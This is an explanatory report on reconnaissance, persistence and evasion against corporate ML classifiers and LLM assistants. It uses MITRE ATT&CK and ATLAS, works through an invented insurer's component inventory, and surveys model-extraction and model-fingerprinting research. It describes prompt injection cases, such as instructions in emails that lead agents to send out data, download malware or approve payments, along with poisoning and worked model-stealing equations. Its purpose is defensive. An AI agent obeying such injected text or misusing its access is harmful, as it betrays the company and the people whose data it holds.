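# Reconnaissance, persistence and evasion in attacks on machine learning systems inside corporate networks

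## Machine learning inside a corporate network, and the three attack stages

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules someone wrote. Companies have long used ML inside their networks, mostly to separate spam from wanted mail, malware from ordinary files, and fraudulent payments from honest ones. More recently, many have added assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These assistants answer employees' questions from internal documents and carry out small tasks. Intruders in a corporate network can attack both kinds of system for the same purposes as they attack a mail server or a laptop. They try to learn what is there, keep their hold on it, and avoid being noticed. Security analysts call these stages reconnaissance, persistence and defense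 evasion.

Attacks on an ML subsystem leave traces in different places from attacks on a conventional host (an ordinary server, laptop or virtual machine). Defenders monitor a conventional host's accounts, processes, files and network connections, and they have good tools for watching all four. An ML subsystem consists of models and their data, pipelines, model files, document stores, settings and serving software. An attacker can alter its behavior by changing some training examples or a single document, without adding an account or a malicious program, so a tool that watches accounts and processes may detect nothing unusual.

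### A classifier and an assistant

A company might use a classifier to screen payments for fraud. It collects past payments and gives each a label y, honest or fraudulent, based on what customers and investigators later reported. A pipeline turns each payment into features x, a row of numbers giving the amount, the hour and the age of the receiving account. The model computes a score f(x; θ) from these features and its parameters θ, the many numbers inside the model that determine its output. Training searches for the θ that makes the scores agree as closely as possible with the labels over all the past payments. The pipeline saves θ in a model file, which a serving program loads to score each new payment. The company blocks the payment if f(x; θ) ≥ t, where t is a threshold that someone chose and stored in a settings file.

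An attacker can target each of these symbols. Altering past values of x or y before training is poisoning. Replacing the model file changes θ directly. Raising t lets more fraud through without changing the data or the model. Anyone who can make a payment controls part of its x, which is enough to attempt model evasion. In model evasion, the attacker gives the model an input that it scores wrongly in the attacker's favor.

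Fraud tactics change, so the company regularly retrains the classifier on recent payments. Some of what outsiders send today becomes training data next month, so an attacker with no access to the network may still be contributing examples.

The assistant, by contrast, usually runs on a finished model that the company takes from a supplier and trains little or not at all. Software cuts internal documents into passages and stores them in an index, the retrieval store. When an employee asks a question, the software looks up the passages closest to it in meaning. It combines them with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), notes saved from earlier conversations (the memory) and descriptions of the available tools, such as a calendar or a mail program. The model receives all this as one text and generates either an answer or a request to use a tool, which the surrounding software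 then carries out. A language model that can call tools in this way is called an agent. An edit to a document takes effect without retraining, once the index has picked it up and a question retrieves the edited passage.

Joining texts into one input creates a weakness that the classifier does not have. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), drawing on a report by the software-security foundation OWASP, explains that the model receives instructions, question and retrieved passages as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Nothing reliably marks some tokens as commands and others as data. The model can therefore treat instructions that an attacker has placed in a document as if they came from the operator, which is called prompt injection. The potential harm depends on what the model is connected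 to. The researcher Simon Willison singles out agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside, because one injected text can make them send the data out. An internal assistant can easily have all three properties, for instance when it indexes incoming mail and is also allowed to send mail.

OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications covers the same components. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, the list includes weaknesses in the index and exposure of hidden context as separate risks. Hidden context covers system prompts, tool descriptions and policy information that users are not meant to see. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover it and to keep passwords and access tokens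 out of it.

### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

Analysts describe intrusions largely in terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. The catalogue is a matrix whose columns are tactics (an attacker's goals) and whose cells are techniques (ways of achieving those goals). Phishing, for example, is a technique for the tactic of initial access. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to the October 2026 version, Rees counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which are more specific variants of techniques.

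A technique can appear under several tactics. Valid Accounts, the use of genuine logins, is listed under initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and stealth because a stolen password lets an intruder enter and return, may give them higher permissions, and makes their activity look like ordinary work. Which tactic applies depends on what the attacker wants from the act.

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from other organizations, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which applied this scheme to machine learning. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. The survey was small and run by a vendor, but it explains why the matrix copied the structure of ATT&CK, so that its intended readers, security analysts, would not have to learn a new framework. Microsoft also reported that attackers on ML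 systems combine phishing and other familiar methods with techniques specific to ML, which is a good reason to use the two catalogues together.

The matrix became ATLAS, whose list of updates begins in June 2021. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version, which included new material on agents. That October, MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, lateral movement (going from one system to the next inside a network). ATLAS has grown quickly since then. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit one collaborative project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A successor to release 2026.07 has therefore probably appeared by November 2026, and anyone who relies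 on where ATLAS places a technique should check the current release first.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026, release 2026.07) links 14 of its 16 tactics to counterparts in the older ATT&CK catalogue. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover what MITRE thought ATT&CK could not express. AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals, to use of a public interface, to indirect use of a product that contains the model. It also includes access to the physical place where data for the model are collected. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in for the target model or crafting inputs to feed it. An attacker can do some of this work offline on his own machines, where the defender cannot monitor it.

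### Reading the labels and the order

ATLAS labels each technique by platform, with labels that include Enterprise, Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. The payment classifier is predictive AI. The assistant is generative, and its tools also make it agentic, so a defender who filters by only one label will miss some of the techniques that apply to it. Searching a company's published research has the Enterprise label because it concerns the organization rather than any one type of model.

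A second label, maturity, records the evidence that a technique works. MITRE defines a technique as "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting. A "demonstrated" technique has succeeded in an exercise against a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an actual attacker. Maturity is a poor guide to difficulty. Release 2026.07 rates reading a company's technical blogs as only feasible, though anyone can do it, and rates acquiring public AI artifacts, such as datasets and model files, as realized. A sub-technique's rating can also differ from that of its parent technique. Acquiring datasets, a sub-technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, is rated only as demonstrated.

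Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that uses these labels to help defenders set priorities. The filter is useful, but a technique becomes "realized" only after somebody detects and reports an attack, so a technique that victims seldom notice can stay at "demonstrated" long after attackers start using it.

Both matrices run from left to right in roughly the order of an intrusion, but Rees warns against reading them as a timetable, because attackers skip columns, go back, and repeat discovery several times. Attacks on ML subsystems can depart from the order entirely. If a company trains on a public dataset that an attacker has already poisoned, the attacker has a foothold before entering the network, and may never enter it. Theft is near the end of the matrix, but it may also lead to another attack. Microsoft found in 2020 that attackers who steal a model typically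 use it for model evasion, since a copy lets them test inputs in private.

### The three stages in the two catalogues

The columns that Rees lists for ATT&CK and the definitions in ATLAS release 2026.07 compare as follows.

| Stage | ATT&CK, October 2026 | ATLAS 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanning, and gathering information about hosts, identities, networks and the organization | Gathering information about the target's AI system, including its AI capabilities and research |
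| Persistence | Techniques such as new accounts, scheduled tasks and programs that start with the machine | Maintaining a foothold through AI artifacts or software, often poisoned data or manipulated models |
| Defense evasion | Two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment | One tactic, avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software |

ATLAS mainly narrows the target of reconnaissance to machine learning systems. An attacker who knows which model family a company uses can obtain a model from that family and use it to prepare an attack, much as one who knows the version of a mail server can look up its flaws. Both catalogues separate reconnaissance from discovery, which is the gathering of information inside the network after entry. An assistant blurs that distinction a little. An intruder with one employee's login can ask it about internal projects, and this is discovery even though the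 intruder ran no scanner and searched no file share by hand.

Persistence changes more when the target is a machine learning system. MITRE ATLAS defines it as keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions, and lists poisoned training data and manipulated models as typical means. These examples go beyond the definition, because an intruder can influence a model after losing access to it. A company may change every password and lock the intruder out completely while its classifier still approves his payments. It makes sense for defenders to count both continued access and continued influence as persistence, and to add retraining to the list of interruptions. Reinstalling a laptop from a clean copy usually removes what an intruder left on its disk, but retraining a model on poisoned data may restore the intruder's foothold.

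ATT&CK version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and version 20 kept the split in October. Cymulate, which sells attack simulations, defines Stealth in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as blending in, for example by disguising a file, and Defense Impairment as disabling or breaking a security control. Defenders test for Stealth by checking whether their detection rules fire, and for Defense Impairment by checking whether their controls withstand tampering.

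ATLAS 2026.07 has not made the same change. Its Defense Evasion tactic still links to the ATT&CK identifier TA0005, which now belongs only to Stealth, and none of its tactics links to Defense Impairment. If an intruder switches off the filter that checks an assistant's inputs, an analyst who follows the link from ATLAS reaches the Stealth column, which covers hiding, even though the attacker disabled a defense and did not hide anything.

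### What ATT&CK added on AI

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for version 20 in October. AI-focused techniques are those in which the AI system is the target or the route to it. In AI-enabled techniques, the attacker uses AI as a tool, as in the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, a campaign that MITRE added to the catalogue. These techniques don't require the victim to have an ML subsystem. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) interprets MITRE's approach as treating AI as a way to make attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions.

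The additions that matter most for the corporate assistant are Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection. In the direct form, the attacker sends the harmful text to the model himself. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Indirect* describes the indirect form, in which the text arrives through a separate channel, such as a database or a website, and the user may never see it. Rees lists both under the execution tactic, beside command interpreters and scheduled tasks. This placement is apt because injected text makes an agent act for the attacker, roughly as a malicious script does with a server. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also mentions the removal of data through AI agents among the new entries.

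The catalogues now overlap on prompt injection but still differ widely on persistence. Rees lists 22 persistence techniques in version 20, and none of their names refers to a model, a training set or a retrieval store. A company that maps its defenses to ATT&CK alone could address all 22 without considering a poisoned dataset.

### Two senses of evasion

An attacker can alter an input until a classifier scores it as harmless. The tactic depends on what the attacker gains. If the input is an email attachment and the classifier filters incoming mail, the attacker gets into the network, and the tactic is initial access. If the input is a program already on a laptop, the security software leaves it alone, and the tactic is defense evasion. If it is a fraudulent payment, the attacker gets the money, and the tactic is impact, the harm at the end of an attack. ATLAS is right to list its technique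 Evade AI Model under all three tactics, because the same technique serves a different goal in each case. ATT&CK lists Valid Accounts under more than one tactic for the same reason.

The confusion comes from how ATLAS defines defense evasion. The first sentence of the definition describes it as trying to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software. The second broadens it to avoiding detection throughout a compromise, but the only example is again evading AI-enabled software such as malware detectors. A reader could reasonably conclude that defense evasion means fooling a model.

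Confusing defense evasion with model evasion can mislead a company in two ways. If a manager asks whether the company has covered defense evasion, the team that tested the malware classifier may say yes, although nobody has checked whether an intruder could edit the assistant's documents and delete the record of the edit. That intruder would evade the defenders without fooling any classifier. An analyst may also tag a fraudulent payment that got past a classifier as defense evasion, and colleagues then search the network for an intruder when the fraudster never entered it. It helps to treat defense evasion as a purpose and model evasion as a means that can serve that purpose or others.

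A third vocabulary, from the American standards institute NIST, adds to the difficulty. NIST published it as a draft taxonomy on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) divides the field by type of ML method, by the life-cycle stage at which an attack occurs, and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. "Stage" here means a stage in the life of the ML system, such as training or use, whereas ATT&CK and ATLAS arrange their columns by what an intruder is trying to do. Poisoning, for example, is classified in a life-cycle scheme by when the attacker touches the data, while in ATLAS it may be preparation or persistence, depending on its use.

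The draft's scheme also takes the attacker's knowledge as given, which helps researchers compare attacks under equal assumptions. A defender also has to ask how the attacker gained that knowledge, which is the subject of reconnaissance, and whether the company could have noticed. The draft's keywords include evasion alongside data poisoning and privacy breach, so the word has its usual research meaning, model evasion. A count of "evasion attacks" from this literature therefore doesn't measure how often intruders escaped notice.

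## Listing the components, who can change them and what is logged

Defenders need a list of what an ML subsystem contains before they can look for a foothold in it. An ordinary asset inventory names machines, programs and their owners, which suits a conventional host. But it leaves out much of what can change a model's behavior, such as the button employees press to report a suspicious email.

The defender makes one row for each component and answers five questions about it:

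- Where does it live: on the company's own server, in a cloud account or with a supplier?
- Who and what can write to it, counting programs and people outside the company?
- Which systems trust its output, in the sense that they act on it without a further check?
- What log would show a change, and how long does the company keep that log?
- Is there a trusted baseline, a version from before any intrusion whose origin and integrity someone can check?

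The third answer helps set priorities, since a fraud model that blocks payments by itself needs closer protection than one that only sorts a reviewer's queue.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft that applies the institute's general security framework to AI, calls for inventories of models, APIs, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. Oddly, it lists these under using AI for defense. For securing AI systems, it says only that standard practice applies to software inventories and that AI inside purchased products can be hard to spot. A phishing classifier is both a defensive tool and a system to secure, and an assistant's keys and permissions should be inventoried too. For securing AI, NIST gives data inventories and maps of data flows priority 1 and hardware inventories priority 3, which makes sense because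 companies already have tools for finding hardware.

The guidance is unfinished. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on the draft, which the institute was still analyzing in spring. Under an executive order of 29 September, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the current version is now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. The institute is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to particular uses of AI. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the first drafts were due by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and the full series in 2027. On 20 October the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only a concept paper and an annotated outline.

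### From training data to service accounts

The defender records the source of each training dataset and every step that alters it. NIST's draft profile notes that some alterations happen in memory during training, so the stored dataset may differ from the data the model learned from. Labels and user feedback need their own row because different people supply them. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, calls for the same security for user feedback as for training data.

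The NSA guidance also recommends making changes visible with an append-only ledger and hashes. An append-only ledger is a record that people can add to but not delete from. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. It cannot show that the file was clean at that time, and nobody knows in advance when an intrusion will begin, so one baseline is rarely enough. A series of dated copies lets the defender go back further.

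Data scientists try out code in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. A notebook may contain a password for the training data, and its code may end up in the production pipeline without review. The pipeline's row should cover its schedule and settings as well as its code. The model registry holds finished model files with their version numbers, and the serving software loads one of them. The defender should note whether it loads a fixed version or the newest. If it loads the newest, anyone who can add a file to the registry can change the running model. MITRE lists registries, notebooks and pipelines among the places an intruder may move to from elsewhere in a network.

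An assistant adds a retrieval store, a memory and tool definitions to the inventory. Tool definitions are the descriptions the model relies on when choosing a tool. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A change of wording could therefore redirect an agent's work, so the inventory should record the version of each definition as well as that of the tool. The agencies recommend that companies keep an approved list of tools and versions and check it regularly.

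The last components to list are service accounts, the logins that programs use. The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and keys. If three agents share one login, a log entry does not show which of them acted.

### An invented insurer

The following insurer is invented, as are all its figures. Its phishing classifier screens 200,000 messages a day. The insurer retrains it every week on the last 90 days of user reports, in which employees mark a message as phishing or a blocked message as safe. Its staff assistant searches 400,000 documents, including mail sent to the claims department, and can open support tickets. A defender's first attempt at six of the rows might look like this:

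| Component | Where it lives | Who and what can write to it | What trusts its output | Log of changes | Trusted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Mail system's database | Every employee; outside senders, through the messages that employees report | Weekly training run | Employee, message and time, kept for 30 days | None |
| Training pipeline | Code repository and one server | Four data scientists; scheduling program | Model registry | Code history and server logs, kept for a year | Last reviewed release |
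| Model registry | Cloud storage | Pipeline's service account; two administrators | Mail filter, which loads the newest model | Cloud access log, kept for a year | Hash and copy of every model since launch |
| Retrieval store | Search server | Indexing program; employees, through shared folders; customers, through the claims mailbox | Assistant | Time of last update only | Nightly copies, sources unchecked |
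| Assistant's memory | Supplier's database | Assistant, from conversations and retrieved documents | Later conversations | None | None |
| Assistant's service account | Company directory | Two administrators | Document search; ticket system | Permission changes, kept for a year | Approved list of permissions |

In the first row, a report stays in the training data for 90 days, long enough to enter 12 or 13 weekly training runs, but after 30 days the insurer deletes the record of who made it. If the classifier starts passing phishing mail, the defender can trace only the most recent third of the reports it was trained on. The insurer should keep these records for more than 90 days, because a problem may take time to notice. It should also save the exact set of reports used in each run.

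The entries in the log column should be tested, because people tend to fill them in from memory or from a product's manual. The defender can make a harmless change, such as adding a marked test document to a shared folder, and then check the log for a record of it. If there is no record, or if it lacks the author or the earlier text, the defender should note that in the row.

### Write access without an account

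A system's access list shows who has direct permission to change a component. To find everyone else, the defender works backwards through the programs that write to it. Let P(c) be the people who can change component c directly or alter those programs, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the sources that the programs read. The full set of writers is

W(c) = P(c) ∪ W(s₁) ∪ W(s₂) ∪ …

The defender applies the same rule to each source, skipping any already covered, until only people remain.

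On the search server, the access list for the insurer's retrieval store shows only administrators and the indexing program. But that program reads the shared folders and the claims mailbox, so any employee who can save a file in those folders can add text to the store, and so can anyone who knows the mailbox's address. A customer can do it by sending an email, without a password or any other access to the network. User reports have a similar weakness, because an outsider writes the message and an employee labels it.

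In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker puts instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware. The customer who writes to the insurer can control the assistant only if an employee's question retrieves that one passage from among 400,000 documents and the model follows the instructions in it. The inventory should still list customers as writers, so that the insurer can choose to keep claims mail in a separate index or label it as untrusted.

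### What ordinary monitoring covers

Endpoint monitoring covers activity on laptops and servers, and network monitoring covers the connections between them. The next table shows how far each type of monitoring covers the same six components, and where each catalogue is useful.

| Component | Endpoint and network monitoring | Use ATT&CK for | Use ATLAS for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Misses false reports; may catch a stolen login | The stolen login, if there is one | Poisoned training data |
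| Training pipeline | Covers logins, processes and changed files | Stolen logins and altered scheduled tasks | The altered model that results |
| Model registry | Covers part: can show an unusual login or upload, not what the new model does | The stolen login | The manipulated model |
| Retrieval store | Misses text that arrives through the indexing program | Indirect prompt injection, as a means of execution | Text that stays in the store as a foothold |
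| Assistant's memory | Misses changes that the assistant makes itself | The injected text that caused the change | The altered memory as a foothold |
| Assistant's service account | Covers use of a stolen key from an unfamiliar machine; misses misuse of the real agent | Stolen keys and added permissions | Prompt injection that steers the agent without its key |

The customer's email shows how an outsider can change the retrieval store without leaving a suspicious record. The mail server accepts the message, and the phishing classifier may let it through because it has no harmful link or attachment. The indexing program then reads the mailbox at its usual hour and writes to the index under its usual account. Both kinds of monitoring record normal work by known programs, and nothing in the records distinguishes the message from a real claim. The insurer would need an index log that links each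 passage to its source and keeps earlier versions of the text.

Most rows need both catalogues because closing the intruder's way in and undoing the lasting change are different repairs. Suppose an intruder uses an administrator's password to upload an altered model to the registry. An analyst working only from ATT&CK would reset the password and search for other places where the intruder used it, but might leave the altered model running. An analyst working only from ATLAS would restore the original model but leave the intruder with a working password. The main exception is user reports. If an employee submits false reports under his own name, there is no stolen login to find, so only ATLAS applies.

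The agencies' guidance similarly recommends ATLAS and OWASP's material for modeling threats to an agent, and ATT&CK for the security work that should precede deployment. It also cautions that ATLAS and OWASP's list focus on language model weaknesses and may miss some attacks specific to agents. MITRE has been adding agent techniques quickly, so that gap is probably shrinking. An analyst who finds no matching technique should still keep the row and describe the threat in plain words.

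### How inventories fail

Some tools never get onto the list. An employee can paste a customer's file into a public chatbot, or connect an AI note-taker to a work calendar, without asking anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. This works against an unregistered agent that tries to log in to company systems, but not against a chatbot in a browser, which needs no login to those systems. NIST's advice to separate AI traffic from human and other automated traffic inside the network may help with the chatbot, though not if the employee uses a phone on a private connection. An update can also add an assistant to a product the company already owns, so the defender has to ask suppliers about new features as well as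 new products.

Companies are also adopting agents so quickly that a yearly inventory goes out of date. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 23% of companies use agentic AI now and 74% expect to use it at least moderately within two years. Such forecasts are often too high, but even half that growth would add many service accounts.

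Inherited permissions are harder to see because each grant may look reasonable. The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only when it deployed the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took these actions. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for him. The insurer's assistant has the same weakness if its account can read all 400,000 documents and the search does not check which of them the employee asking may read. The assistant's row should therefore list everyone who can give it instructions, as well as the two administrators who manage its account.

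Model versions also go unrecorded. A supplier may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, and software that always loads the newest file may not record which one it loaded. When the assistant's answers change, the defender then cannot tell an attack from an update. Logging the model and system prompt versions with every answer takes little effort and lets the defender tell them apart.

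Whether to log prompts in full is a harder decision. An insurer's staff will ask about medical claims and colleagues' pay, so a complete log would contain private data that an intruder would want. It would also grow quickly. If each question brings in ten passages of 300 words, it adds 3,000 words to the log, plus the question and answer themselves. The agencies acknowledge that agents produce bulky, repetitive logs that are hard to extract anything useful from. Logging the classifier takes much less storage. At one kilobyte per message, its scores and model versions take up 200 megabytes a day, or 18 gigabytes over 90 days.

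A reasonable compromise for the assistant is to log the time, the employee, the identifier and version of each passage, every change to memory and every tool call, and to keep the full text for a short period with tightly restricted access. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested logging outcomes as well as actions. For the insurer, this means recording both the assistant's request to open a ticket and the ticket it opened. A shared request number would let an investigator match that ticket to the question that prompted it.

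This shorter log works only if the retrieval store keeps old versions. If the store overwrites a document, the identifier leads to the current text, and nobody can see what text the model received at the time. The NSA guidance recommends saving each lasting change to a data element as a new entry, but acknowledges that companies sometimes have to delete old material. If privacy rules require the insurer to delete a document, it can still keep the date of deletion and, if the rules allow, a hash. The agencies also advise denying agents write access to their own logs, because an attacker who controls an agent could otherwise delete the evidence.

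## Reconnaissance: what an attacker can learn, and how to limit and notice it

An attacker who wants to interfere with an ML subsystem needs much the same inventory as the defender, but has to build it from outside. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, contrast this work with reconnaissance against conventional systems, where attackers scan a network for operating system versions and open ports (the numbered channels on which a machine's services accept connections). To prepare an attack on machine learning, they look for research papers, blog posts and public ML artifacts. They can also query a model through its public interface as legitimate users, without access to its code or training data, and study its outputs. Once inside the network, they can read the company's own files.

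Defenders can detect only some of this activity. A company does not know who has read its conference papers, but queries to a model and an intruder's reading of a settings file can both leave a record if the right logs are turned on.

### Papers, job notices and code

Published research often describes a method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. MITRE notes in ATLAS that companies commonly take an open model architecture and train it further on their own data, so even the name of the architecture helps an attacker build a realistic stand-in for the company's model. Engineering blogs tend to be more practical than papers and may describe the software around a model and how to reach it. Company websites list staff names and roles, and app stores show which of a company's products contain AI.

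Job postings can reveal just as much. If a company advertises for an engineer with experience of a particular vector database (an index that finds texts by similarity of meaning), a reader can guess which database its assistant searches. The posting is weak evidence by itself because the company may be planning a change, but a blog post or conference talk may confirm the guess.

Code repositories are riskier because they can contain working secrets. In April 2026 MITRE added a sub-technique for acquiring public agent configuration files, which list an agent's tools and may include its system prompt and its keys to other services. A developer can publish such a file by accident along with the rest of a project. The company then has to replace every key in the file, even if it deletes the file, because somebody may already have copied it.

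Deciding whether to release models and datasets is harder. A company may publish a model to attract researchers or to let customers check its work, but if the production system uses parts of that model, attackers can study those parts directly. If the company hosts the files on its own servers, it at least has a record of downloads, as MITRE notes. But a download from an unfamiliar address is weak evidence of an attack, because the files were released for outsiders to use.

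MITRE advises companies to limit what they publish about their AI systems, including organizational details from which outsiders could infer the technical ones. This advice has a price in recruitment and scientific reputation, and it does nothing about papers already in circulation. I would be surprised

 if many companies could keep their choice of model secret for long, so it makes more sense to hunt for published keys and settings files, and to plan as if outsiders already know the model's family.

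### Exposed AI servers

Scanning is the only kind of outside reconnaissance that resembles conventional reconnaissance. MITRE separates it from reading public material because the attacker contacts the victim's systems, and rates it as "realized". Attackers may look for public chat agents or for open ports that belong to AI development tools. They may also email a company's service addresses and check the replies for signs that an agent handles the mailbox, and the mail server can't distinguish these emails from ordinary inquiries.

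Some of these scans find language models that anyone can use. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, normally accepts connections only from the same machine and asks for no password. If its owner opens it to the network without adding a login, anyone who can reach it can use it. In *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (2025), Cisco's research group Talos searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, and found about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, roughly a fifth of which had models ready to respond to requests. *Silent Brothers* (2026), by SentinelLABS and Censys, reported 175,000 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning, nearly half of them set up for tool calling.

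The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Talos briefly searched an index, while the later survey collected addresses for most of a year. The later total can include a home computer several times if its address changes, and it counts a server that was online for one afternoon the same as a permanent one. Neither number shows how many of the machines belong to companies. It is more useful for a defender to know which of the company's own machines are exposed, and they can check this easily by scanning the company's addresses from outside and comparing the results with the inventory.

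### What a confidence score reveals

A classifier that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" tells the user much less than one that also returns a score. The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. For a payment with 20 features,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b)),

where w₁ to w₂₀ are the weights and b is a constant. Anyone who knows the exact probability can undo the conversion:

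ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b.

The user chose the x values and can calculate the left side, so each query gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns. Twenty-one queries are enough to find them all if none of the equations follows from the others. Suppose a query with every feature at zero returns a probability of 0.2. The left side is then b, so b is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If changing only the first feature to 1 raises the probability to 0.5, the left side becomes 0, and w₁ must be about 1.39.

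Tramèr, Zhang, Juels and colleagues (2016) described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They tested it and related methods on commercial services run by Amazon and BigML, and recovered near-perfect copies of several types of model. The work is now mainly of historical interest for large neural networks, which don't reduce to one small set of linear equations, but simple models are still used for fraud and credit decisions.

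With labels alone, the user learns only which side of the threshold a payment falls on. Each answer gives an inequality instead of an equation and carries at most one bit of information. Multiplying the weights and the distance from the threshold by the same positive number changes no label, so labels can determine at most 20 of the 21 numbers, up to that common factor. Determining each of the 20 to ten binary digits takes at least 200 answers, and usually more, because few queries split the remaining possibilities evenly. Leaving out the scores makes copying slower, but Tramèr and colleagues warned that it still permits harmful copying.

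Rounding the scores helps less evenly. A printed score of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the left side of the equation could be anywhere between 4.18 and 5.29. For a printed score of 0.50, the range is only −0.02 to 0.02. An attacker who can find inputs with scores near 0.50 therefore loses little accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can set every feature. Someone making real payments can choose the amount and the hour, but cannot give the receiving account an arbitrary age, and may not know how the pipeline turns a payment into numbers. Setting every feature is easier through an internal interface that accepts rows of features directly, such as one that data scientists use for testing.

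MITRE also describes attackers finding scores that users were not meant to see, either in logs or in the full responses behind a simple display. In another technique, Discover AI Model Ontology, attackers learn which classes a model can output, which they may read in documentation or reconstruct through repeated queries. The list is obvious for a spam filter, but for a classifier that sorts internal requests into 40 categories, it could reveal how a company divides up its work and which categories go to a person for approval.

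### Identifying a language model from its answers

Asking an assistant which model it runs on is an unreliable way to find out. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that few of the models they tested correctly gave their own name or origin, and only one gave its exact version. Some gave the name of a competitor's product, usually because their developers had trained them on that product's outputs. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

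The researchers instead built a tool that compares patterns across several answers, much as network scanners identify an operating system by its reactions to unusual packets. They looked for questions with two properties. Different model versions should answer a question differently, and one version should answer it consistently even if the operator changes the system prompt or the randomness of the output. With d as a measure of the difference between two answers, a good question q makes

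E[d(v(q), v′(q))]

large for different versions v and v′, while keeping

E[d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q)))]

small for different configurations s and s′ of the same version. E stands for the average.

Questions about the model's maker and training were good for telling models apart, because even invented answers tended to be distinctive. Requests that models refuse were good for this too, and also gave consistent results, since each model has its own way of refusing that stays the same under most system prompts. Random strings were poor questions by themselves but sometimes useful in combination. Pasquini and colleagues selected eight complementary questions from about 50 candidates.

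One model converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network then combines the numbers from all eight exchanges and selects one of 42 known versions. To train the network, the researchers simulated 75 application configurations for each version, varying the system prompt and the randomness of the answers, and sometimes adding retrieved passages or instructions to reason step by step. They tested it on configurations whose prompts, templates and most other settings had not appeared in training.

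| Test of LLMmap by Pasquini and colleagues | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 42 known versions, three questions | 90% |
| 42 known versions, eight questions | 95.3% |
| Matching against stored signatures, versions used in training | 91% |
| Matching against stored signatures, versions left out of training | 81.2% |

The last row is the best guide to everyday use because new models appear constantly, and a practical tool needs to recognize them without being retrained. LLMmap can store a signature for each new version and find the closest match, as the network scanner Nmap does with operating systems. With eight questions, its accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mostly because it confused that model with closely related ones, including a version that another company had trained further.

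*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on a harder task, tracing altered models back to their originals. LLMmap ranked the correct original first in 5 of 22 cases and among the top three in 11. The 95.3% figure applies only to recognizing unaltered versions. If a company trains an open model further on its own data, an outsider may therefore have trouble identifying the original. But an attacker can try all three top candidates, and in half the cases one of them was correct.

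The original tests were also limited. The 42 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers drew the application's framework from a set in which four-fifths of the entries had neither retrieval nor step-by-step instructions. A corporate assistant that answers almost only from internal documents could reveal less about its model to the tool. However, Pasquini and colleagues did identify the model behind a web-search chat application that they ran locally.

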